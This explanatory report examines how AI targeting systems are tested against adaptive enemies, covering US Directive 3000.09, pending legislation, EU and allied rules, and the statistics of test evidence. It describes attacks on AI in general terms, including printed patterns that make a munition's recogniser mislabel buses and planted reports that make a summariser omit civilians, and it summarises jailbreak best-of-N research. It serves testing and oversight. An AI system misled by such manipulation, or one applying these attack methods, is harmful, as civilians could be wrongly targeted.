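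If the requirements for the munition's recogniser list rain, dust and smoke but not printed patterns, the recogniser could satisfy the narrower clause without being tested against such patterns. Section 3 opens with the general aim that weapons should function against adaptive adversaries, and a careful tester would read the clause together with that aim. But a programme that is behind schedule has an incentive to rely on the narrower clause, so the legal reviewer should check the design requirements as well as the test results.

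Section 3 applies whichever acquisition route a programme takes. It requires developmental and operational testing, repeated cyber tests, and analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. This helps against an enemy who adapts. When a new kind of camouflage appears, engineers can photograph it and retrain the recogniser. But the retrained model needs testing again, so testing must also be quick.

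The directive requires further testing of changes made after the first operational tests, to show that they have not degraded "critical safety features". Testers must look for new operating states. The munition's existing states might be searching, tracking and diving. If an update also lets it circle and wait, testers have to examine that new state separately. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

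This method suits hand-written software better than a learned model. After retraining, the munition would have no new states, since it would still search, track and dive, but it might dive at different vehicles. The duty to retest then depends on the directive's broader phrase "any further changes" and on whether engineers have listed the recogniser's decisions as a critical safety feature. They should list them, because an error in these decisions could make the munition kill the wrong people.

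### Who can refuse a weapon

Under the directive, the military departments carry out most of the testing. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental tests, and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing AI. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves operational test plans for major programmes and others the office oversees, and judges whether testing, including testing against possible adversary action, has been rigorous enough.

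An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. Before development, the officials verify that there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". Before fielding, they verify that tests have assessed its performance under those conditions and that the legal review is complete.

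Many weapons are exempt from review by these senior officials. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks (provided that an operator supervises them and they engage objects rather than people), and systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements in Section 3, but the senior officials do not check the results.

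The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not extend to Section 3, so a programme that receives one should still test against an adaptive enemy. The risk is that the testing is poor and nobody senior notices. Congress has responded by requiring more information. Under the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The notice must be unclassified, though it may include a classified annex, and must give the reasons for the waiver, the weapon it covers and how long it should last. An earlier act requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

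These duties give Congress information, but no power to veto a particular weapon. They would nonetheless show if waivers had become routine.

### When the enemy's methods change

Under paragraph 1.2.c(2), a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if it differs substantially from what officials approved, including in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures". Senior officials must approve the modified weapon before development and again before fielding. This is an unusually clear trigger for retesting because the enemy's expected methods are part of what officials approved.

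The paragraph concerns modified weapons, so, read literally, it does not apply when the munition stays the same and only the enemy's camouflage changes. Another part of the directive covers that case less strictly, by requiring the military departments to provide monitoring to identify when changes in the system's design or "operational environment" call for more testing. New camouflage could therefore lead to another test without another approval.

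The list can also be read more broadly. It includes an enemy's countermeasures, which are not part of the weapon, and this suggests that a change in them alone could take a weapon outside its earlier approval. That reading makes more sense for civilians, who face the same risk whether the software or the enemy's deception is new. But the wording allows either reading, and a commander in the middle of a campaign has little reason to choose the one that would suspend a weapon's use.

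Either reading works only if there is a record of the countermeasures officials expected at the time of approval. The directive does not explicitly require one. Without it, the military department would struggle to show that the enemy's current methods differ substantially from those in the approval.

### Software outside the directive

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapon systems. Some of these exclusions are harmless here. An unguided bomb, for example, has no recognition software to fool. Excluding unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons is more of a problem.

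An army could install the same recogniser in the munition and in an unarmed reconnaissance drone that sends target coordinates to an artillery battery. The directive clearly covers the munition. It excludes the drone as an unarmed platform, although a pattern that causes the recogniser to misclassify a bus as an army lorry could be just as deadly there. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying, prioritising and suggesting targets, but only when a weapon system performs them. The directive may therefore cover the drone's recogniser only if the department treats the drone, its data link and the guns as one weapon system rather than as three pieces of equipment.

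The headquarters summariser is more clearly outside these rules. It is not a weapon, and the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative AI, so neither document requires anyone to test whether a planted informant's report could make the summariser omit a family on the second floor from its summary.

For the systems it does cover, the manual adds a safeguard that the directive lacks: independent test data. This data protects less well against an enemy than against an overfitted model, because a fixed set of images cannot adapt to the model's responses as an enemy can. Testers therefore also need a red team, although its successes do not show how often the recogniser errs when nobody is attacking it.

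Congress has partly addressed the gap for decision-support software. The fiscal 2026 act requires a Pentagon team to develop, by June 2027, a standard framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A major system is one that at least 500 people in the department use each year, excluding systems used only for research or testing. This threshold would exclude a summariser that only thirty targeting officers use, though it would probably cover one used in every headquarters. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems in the most consequential roles might have only a few users. A threshold based on the number of strikes a system influences would be harder to administer but would reflect the danger much better.

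The same act requires a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning, adversarial tampering and insider threats. The Pentagon must extend the resulting practices to its contractors through procurement rules or similar action. It must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Neither provision sets a minimum score for models, and the schedule is slow for a field in which companies release new frontier models many times a year.

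### The president's order to revise the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Donald Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 by early September. The memorandum's main aim was faster adoption, and Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that it directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers.

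The Pentagon appears not to have published a revised directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 text remains the latest public version. The fiscal 2024 defence act requires the Pentagon to brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. Members of Congress could therefore learn of a revision before the public does.

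It is hard to predict what the Pentagon will do with the adversary clauses. In his January 2026 AI strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. A revision of the directive based on that view might require fewer senior approvals or widen the exemptions. It would not necessarily weaken testing against an enemy, because a weapon that fails when the other side uses decoys is of little use, even to a force that prioritizes speed. Clauses that protect civilians but do little for the mission seem more at risk. Any change would also affect company contracts that cite the directive.

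Tan argued in July for updating the directive's definitions rather than overhauling them. An update that covered unarmed platforms and targeting software would do more for adversarial testing than any rewording of the clause about adaptive adversaries, which is already fairly strong.

### Turning the policy into law

In June 2026, several members of Congress introduced bills that would write parts of the directive into law. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can reissue the directive, but only Congress could change those parts once they were law. The bill with the best prospects was *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 defence act, which the Senate Armed Services Committee reported in mid-June. It included a section on policy for autonomous weapons and the acquisition of AI, and another on human oversight of the use of force.

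The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee's approach as largely favourable to autonomous weapons. The bill urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and codified the directive's review process. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that weapons worked as expected against adaptive adversaries, although the director's office faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Systems would need fail-safe mechanisms, a way for operators to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

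The committee's text mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's provisions on reviews cover autonomous weapons and "supporting artificial intelligence capabilities" (Office of Senator Coons, 2026). The bill's requirement on human judgment would extend to any AI capability the department uses, subject to exemptions. If the final law kept that scope, the summariser might come under a statutory review for the first time. That would arguably be the bill's largest practical change, since the directive already contains the adversary standard for weapons.

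The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, is more detailed on testing. Senator Adam Schiff's bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets. It repeats much of the directive almost word for word, so the differences are easy to find.

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | HALO Act, as introduced |
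|---|---|---|
| The enemy in tests | Adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures | Adaptive adversaries |
| Civilians in tests | No explicit requirement, though the design must account for risks to non-targets | Realistic civilian presence, activities, actions and reactions |
| Red teaming | No mention by name | Official test guidance must include a red-team assessment |
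| New review when expected countermeasures change | If they differ substantially and fall outside the earlier approval | If they differ materially |
| Cyber testing | Repeated, with no fixed interval | Every quarter |
| Supervised defence of bases and crewed platforms against incoming attacks | Exempt from senior review | Exempt, unless the engagement zone includes densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure |
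| Records after fielding | Standards for collecting data | A central repository of incidents, failures and unintended behaviour |

The clause on civilians is the most valuable addition. A test range with only soldiers and empty target vehicles would never reveal the danger of the figurines in the market, because that deception depends on villagers carrying them home. The HALO Act would require testers to include people who behave as civilians do and an enemy who exploits them. The bill also allows, but does not require, tests of whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject the software's recommendations. These tests should be mandatory, because an operator who cannot reject a recommendation is a poor safeguard against manipulated software.

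The red-team clause requires the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to issue guidance on testing, which must include an assessment of how vulnerable a weapon is to adversarial manipulation under operationally realistic conditions. The clause does not specify who should be on the red team, how much access or time it should have, or what result would prevent fielding. Unless the guidance rules it out, a weapons programme could count one afternoon's work by two people as a red-team assessment.

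The HALO Act and the committee's standard, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, use the shorter wording from the opening of Section 3 and leave out the directive's phrase about "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Congress could mean this as a stricter standard, but no weapon functions as anticipated against every conceivable enemy, so testers would still have to set some limit. It would be better to keep the longer phrase and require a written threat model, so that reviewers could see the limit and challenge it.

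The House passed its own defence bill in July. A House subcommittee had proposed a section on updating the policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, according to a draft published by the House Armed Services Committee. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called the negotiated text but did not list which provisions had survived. The House released a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences.

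The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a counterpart to at least one of the Senate's testing provisions, a section with the same title on improving an alternative test and evaluation pathway for selected programmes. The House version also has sections on the deputy directors and annual reports of the operational test office, and on a test repository with regional hubs. These sections concern how testing is organised rather than what a test against an enemy must show. Until Congress passes a final text and the president signs it, the adaptive-adversary standard remains department policy, which the Pentagon has been ordered to revise.

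### The European Union tests the model but exempts the weapon

European law explicitly requires adversarial testing, but the requirement applies to commercial AI. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act backs adversarial testing with the heaviest financial penalty of any text compared here. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

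Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers public and private users, whether or not the system has been modified. The act's explanatory recitals describe public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. That law requires states to review new weapons, but it has no equivalent of Article 55's requirement for adversarial testing.

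The exclusion covers only AI systems, meaning finished applications, while Article 55 regulates the general-purpose models they are built on. Suppose an army builds its summariser on a commercial language model also sold to banks and hospitals. The summariser is exempt, but the company that sells the model must still test the model, so the army receives one that a red team has already attacked.

That red team was probably looking for systemic risks, which are large-scale harms to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A provider might test whether the model helps a user to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Article 55 gives it no particular reason to test whether a false report from one informant changes a half-page summary of a village, so a model could pass the provider's tests and still mislead the officer. The provider's documentation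 would be a useful starting point for a weapons reviewer, but the reviewer would be wrong to treat it as evidence about targeting.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk civilian systems to be resilient against attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, including data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and adversarial examples. High-risk systems include those that recognise people at a distance, such as the cameras police use to search crowds for a suspect. EU law therefore requires these cameras to withstand deceptive inputs, but it does not require the same of a camera that guides a munition to its target.

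EU member states can close this gap without amending the AI Act. When a defence ministry buys AI, it could require the evidence described in Articles 15 and 55, adjusted for the battlefield. This would make sense for ministries that lack test organisations like the Pentagon's, as long as they wrote a new threat model instead of reusing the civilian one.

### Allied principles

Britain's main rulebook is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It binds the ministry and the armed forces as internal policy. It covers AI across defence, while the American directive covers only weapons, so the summariser would fall under it. Organisations within defence appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Teams assess the ethical risks of their projects and refer the more serious ones to higher officials.

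The publication implements five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The reliability principle requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". The ministry must keep reviewing and testing the systems' performance, especially as they learn or enter new contexts, which gives British testers a reason to retest when a system moves to a new theatre. The publication describes the opponent less specifically than the American text, which explicitly requires testing against one, but a British reviewer could reasonably infer the same duty from the words "robust and secure".

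NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021. Under the reliability principle, AI applications should have explicit, well-defined uses, and their safety, security and robustness should be tested and assured within those uses throughout their life. NATO's AI strategy separately commits the allies to protecting AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage, but it does not require tests in which someone attempts them. A revised strategy in 2024 called for an alliance-wide network for testing and evaluating AI, which could eventually give smaller members access to red teams they could not afford alone. The principles have no enforcement procedure, and each ally applies them through its own rules.

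The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not, and it is not legally binding. Under it, endorsing states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of military AI lawful, and should have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications. They should also subject military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing" within well-defined uses and throughout its life. For systems that keep learning, they should check that critical safety features have not degraded. The State Department counts decision-support systems as military AI, so the declaration covers software that Directive 3000.09 excludes.

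Much of this language comes from the Pentagon, which in 2020 adopted an ethical principle calling for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses across a system's life. The 2023 directive reproduces that principle, and the NATO principle and the declaration use nearly the same words. The declaration's line about critical safety features also resembles Section 3 of the directive. But neither the NATO principle nor the declaration includes the directive's clause about adaptive adversaries. An army could therefore comply with the declaration by testing its munition thoroughly, in a carefully defined setting, against targets that never try to deceive it.

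There may be good reasons for the omission, since a text that dozens of states can accept has to be general, and governments are reluctant to discuss in public how an enemy might defeat their weapons. But a short reference to testing against foreseeable countermeasures would have revealed no secrets, and it would have given reviewers in every endorsing state something to cite.

### The United Nations talks

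The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its parties work by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. One restates the duty to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Another is that risk assessment and mitigation should be part of the design, development, testing and deployment of weapons that use emerging technologies.

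Another principle does mention an adversary: states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider safeguards that include "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". This is weaker than the American requirement because states only have to consider the safeguards, not test whether they work. A state could comply by discussing spoofing at one meeting and recording that it had done so.

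In 2023 the group of government experts that conducts the talks agreed on measures that states should take when necessary to comply with the law of armed conflict. The measures include training operators and limiting the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits reduce the harm that a successful deception can cause, but a reviewer still has to find out whether a deception works before deciding how strict the limits should be.

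The parties then asked the group to formulate elements of a possible instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The talks in November 2026 did not settle that question and produced no binding international standard for testing autonomous weapons against an adversary. A state that wants to require such testing will have to do so in its own procurement rules and weapons reviews. The directive's sentence on adaptive adversaries is the best existing wording to start from.

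## Statistical theory: what a finite number of tests can prove

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work but does not quantify it. Testers can use statistics to do so, by calculating the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run of successful tests, provided that the tests resemble the conditions of use.

### The bound for failure-free tests

Suppose the munition's recogniser has an unknown probability p of labelling a civilian vehicle as military. It gets one vehicle right with probability 1 − p, and n vehicles in a row with probability (1 − p)^n if the trials are independent. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

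(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is under 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 trials without a failure, and showing that it is under 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the number of trials rises from about 3 times the 1,000 or 10,000 to 4.6 times, according to tables that Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) drew up in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* for engineers who assess safety equipment.

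After a single failure, the tester needs many more tests to support the same claim, because the software may have failed only once by chance.

| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed with no failures (95% confidence) | Trials needed with one failure (95% confidence) | Trials needed with no failures (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 459 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 4,603 |
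| Under 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 | About 46,000 |

A tester who planned 2,995 trials and saw one failure can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630. Continuing to 4,742 trials in order to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 gives the weapon a second chance to pass. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, allowing this extension raises its chance of passing from 5 per cent to almost 8 per cent. The test plan should therefore fix the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before anyone sees a result.

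Repeated submissions cause a similar problem. If a contractor submits 20 versions in turn, each with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one completes 2,995 trials without a failure is about 64 per cent. A reviewer should ask how many versions failed before the one in the report.

The bound also covers only the kind of trial the tester counted. If 300 of the 2,995 vehicles were buses, the result supports only a claim of under 1 in 100 for buses. A reviewer who wants to approve the munition separately for each combination of five kinds of weather and four kinds of terrain, at 1 in 1,000 each, needs nearly 60,000 clean trials.

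### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Civil aviation encountered these limits on testing decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. A system at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

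Engineers had hoped to shorten testing with reliability growth models, which use the record of past repairs to predict the failure rate after the latest one. Butler and Finelli tried these models on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. They fitted a curve to those figures and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

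Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. The reliability calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing this at such low failure rates again takes an impossible amount of testing. The same objection applies to a munition with two recognisers, which may well make the same mistake if both were trained on the same photographs.

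Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) after considering a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice. Combining different kinds of evidence supported stronger claims, but these often still fell short of the requirement by several orders of magnitude. The remaining options were to accept the system with limited confidence, refuse it, or openly set a less demanding requirement. They regarded setting a lower requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk.

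Computers have since become fast enough to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this helps but stand by their basic message. With enough simulated trials, the main doubt is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is right. Tests on a million computer-generated lorries would support a very low failure rate for computer-generated lorries, but that rate would carry over to real lorries only if the simulator were realistic.

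They also complain that other writers credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which they never set. The limit depends on the system and the budget. This is somewhat reassuring for weapons reviewers, since nobody expects a munition to choose targets as reliably as an airliner's controls must work, and a large programme could record 30,000 encounters with civilian vehicles. But if an army's munitions scan ten million civilian vehicles during a war, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 1,000 false identifications. To support an expected total below one, testers would need about 30 million trials without a false identification.

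One response is to require less reliability from the software. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, derives an upper limit on the expected number of accidents by taking into account safeguards outside the software and engineers' correction of faults after failures in service. This approach is sensible for equipment whose failures are noticed, but it is less useful for a munition, because nobody will correct the fault if the army records a burnt-out bus as a destroyed lorry.

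### What the arithmetic assumes

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they are drawn from the conditions of use, and that the software stays the same. It also assumes that testers notice any failures that occur.

Testers can easily mistake pictures from a camera for independent trials. Five minutes of video at ten pictures a second yields 3,000 pictures, which would be enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if each picture were an independent trial. If the video shows only six vehicles, the tester has closer to six trials, and six trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 40 per cent. For the munition, a trial should be an encounter with a new vehicle in a new place.

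A change to the software restarts the count. If engineers retrain the recogniser after a failure, adding the old clean trials to the new ones combines results from two different models. The old results may still help predict the new model's performance, but they no longer support the bound.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that testers must detect every failure. This is hard with the summariser, because somebody has to compare each summary with its sources to notice omissions. If the checkers catch four omissions in five, a run with no detected omissions has to be about a quarter longer, some 3,750 summaries, to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000.

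Automated graders make large test runs practical but introduce errors. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents a security test of 25 attack scenarios in which a language model judges whether each attack worked. The judge was right 92 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, 3,000 trials would include about 240 wrong verdicts, far too many to establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 unless people checked the verdicts. The test is better suited to its purpose of finding out whether a model is vulnerable at all. Even if a model withstood 25 randomly chosen attacks, the result would support only the claim that such attacks succeed less than about 11 per cent of the time.

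### Random trials and chosen inputs

An enemy breaks the assumption about the conditions of use. Ladkin and Littlewood want the inputs in testing and in use to have an identical distribution, meaning that each input turns up equally often in both, and they give an example to show why a similar distribution is not enough. In the example, a particular combination of inputs switches a piece of critical software into maintenance mode. The combination does not appear in the operating records, so the software looks reliable. In a new installation, the combination turns up now and then, and each time the software stops doing its job. They add in a footnote that a malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continually.

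Random testing can miss a fault in a learned model that an enemy could exploit. Suppose one input in a million makes the recogniser mistake a bus for an army lorry. The chance of meeting such an input in 3,000 random trials is 0.3 per cent, so the tests will almost certainly miss the fault, and the testers will correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. An enemy who has found the input can paint it on every bus in a town, raising the failure rate there to close to 100 per cent.

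An attacker with a copy of the model can search for a rare fault directly instead of making a million random guesses. The attacker calculates which small change to a picture most increases the score for the wrong label, makes that change, and repeats. Developers train the model in essentially the same way, except that they change the parameters instead of the picture. How rarely a fault appears in ordinary use therefore gives little indication of how hard it is for an enemy to find.

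Testers should report results for each enemy countermeasure separately, with the worst one first. Suppose they instead collect 50 known decoys and patterns, draw from them at random and calculate a bound on the failure rate for the mixture. The bound would hold for an enemy who also chose at random, but a competent one would choose whatever worked best. If one of the 50 always fools the recogniser and the rest never do, the average failure rate is 2 per cent, while the army will face a rate of 100 per cent. Even separate results will not cover a countermeasure that nobody thought of.

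The reviewer still needs random trials to learn how often weather and chance cause errors, but these trials cannot replace a deliberate search for inputs that make the system fail.

### Repeated attempts

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if the enemy can try it often. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. An enemy might make 1,000 attempts against the summariser by sending slightly different false messages over channels that it knows the army intercepts. To make as many attempts against the munition, it would need 1,000 painted vehicles or a captured copy to practise on.

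The formula assumes that every task is equally vulnerable, which is rarely true. Suppose one task in a thousand fails every time and the others never fail. The average chance per attempt is 0.1 per cent, but after 1,000 attempts on each task, the attacker has still broken only one task in a thousand. Two systems with the same single-attempt score can therefore carry very different risks.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates this variation from a small number of attempts. It studies jailbreaks, which get a language model to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. The researchers attack each harmful request 100 times, count the successes, and fit a curve to the spread of success rates across requests. The curve gives a number, α, that determines how quickly the share of requests that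 no attack has broken shrinks as attempts increase. To predict that share after N attempts, they multiply the share after n attempts by (n/N)^α. For example, if 60 per cent of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 30 per cent should survive 1,000.

On average, the forecasts for 1,000 attempts missed the true success rate by 1.66 percentage points, against about 12 for a simpler method. One attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a report that gives only single-attempt results can rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers hold only for the requests and the combination of attacker, model and judge they tested. The forecast therefore covers an enemy who repeats a known kind of attack, but not an enemy who invents a better kind.

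### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A related method tries to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that looks harmless after one answer may produce a dangerous answer once in every 500 tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It measures how close each prompt came to causing a failure, even when none occurred.

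They first estimate this probability for every prompt in a test set. They then plot the ten highest values on a doubly logarithmic scale and fit a straight line showing how the highest value grows with the number of prompts. By extending the line, they can use 1,000 prompts to estimate the highest value among 100,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records, justifies this method.

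In the main experiment, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make it. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the margin is wide for a weapons reviewer, because a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean a true risk anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. In tests over a range of sample sizes, the method underestimated the worst prompt's risk about a third of the time.

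Testers could apply this method to the summariser. They would run each of 1,000 bundles of intelligence reports through the model many times, record how often the summaries left out the civilians, and use the ten worst bundles to forecast the results for 100,000. The method is harder to apply to the munition, because an image recogniser normally gives the same answer to the same picture. Testers would need another measure of how close the recogniser came to an error, perhaps its score for the wrong label, and would have to show that this measure followed the same pattern.

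The method fails if later inputs come from a different source. Jones and colleagues tested it only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test set and with adversaries who do not adapt, though they acknowledge that real adversaries may change their prompts in response to the model. Because the line is fitted to ten points, an unlucky sample can also make its slope badly wrong.

There are two objections to deliberately searching for failures. The search may miss failures by looking in the wrong place, which is true for both weapons and chatbots. It may also find failures too rare to matter in practice. The second objection is fair when the users are ordinary customers, but it mostly disappears against an enemy, who can make a rare input common. The remaining question is whether the enemy could produce that input in the field.

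### Mathematical guarantees

Certified robustness uses a proof instead of a sample of possible attacks. For a particular picture, the proof shows that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's output, whatever method the attacker uses. The usual measure of size is the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the picture's colour values.

Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable way to obtain such a guarantee, since it works with almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If one label wins by a large margin, a small change to the original picture cannot shift enough of the votes to overturn it. The guaranteed radius is

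r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

where σ is the strength of the noise, a is a cautious low estimate of the winning label's share, b is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With σ at 0.5, a at 90 per cent and b at 10 per cent, the radius is about 0.64. The system estimates the shares from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee itself carries a small chance of error.

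*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied the method to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With colour values running from 0 to 1, the classifier was both correct and provably stable for changes smaller than 0.5 on 49 per cent of the pictures. Later work has improved on that score, and other methods avoid the random element. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) limits how quickly the network's output can change as the picture changes, which gives a guarantee with no sampling error. It describes such networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had no more than 32 million.

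An L2 distance of 0.5 is tiny. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it would let an attacker who altered every colour value equally shift each by only about a third of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. A painted patch that covers 5 per cent of the same picture and changes each colour value there by half the range has an L2 distance of about 43, more than 80 times the guaranteed radius. The guarantee therefore does not come close to covering physical disguises such as paint, netting and plywood.

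Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) also note in *Position* that the usual guarantees are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting an object, because this can produce a large L2 distance even though the object still looks the same to a person. They add that a guarantee does not show that the answer is right. If an enemy has already disguised a bus as a lorry, the system can certify "lorry" and prove that small further changes won't alter the mistake. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would get a certificate for all of them. Cullen and colleagues warn that the word "certified" may lead users to neglect other defences.

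They consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. This is reasonable if the threat model includes someone who tampers slightly with the digital picture between the camera and the recogniser, because the guarantee then rules out a whole family of attacks, which no amount of red teaming could do. The guarantee offers little protection against an enemy who changes the scene in front of the camera. It also doesn't apply to the summariser's text, because it is defined by a distance between colour values. Researchers have begun to certify text classifiers against a limited number of edits, but a planted report adds whole paragraphs, which is more than those certificates cover.

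### What a test report can state

A report's wording should match the kind of evidence behind it. The figures below are illustrative, except for the certified score, which comes from Cohen and colleagues.

| Evidence | A sentence the report can contain | A conclusion it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 clean random trials | "With 95 per cent confidence, this version mislabels fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles in the conditions sampled." | The rate will hold when an enemy chooses the inputs. |
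| A successful attack | "This printed pattern made this version label a bus as a lorry in nine passes out of ten." | Nine in ten ordinary buses are at risk. |
| An unsuccessful search for attacks | "A team with a copy of the model found no working pattern in six weeks." | No such pattern exists. |
| A forecast of rare failures | "If later reports resemble those tested, we expect the worst of 90,000 to lose the civilians in about 1 summary in 50, give or take a factor of ten." | The forecast covers reports that an enemy has planted. |
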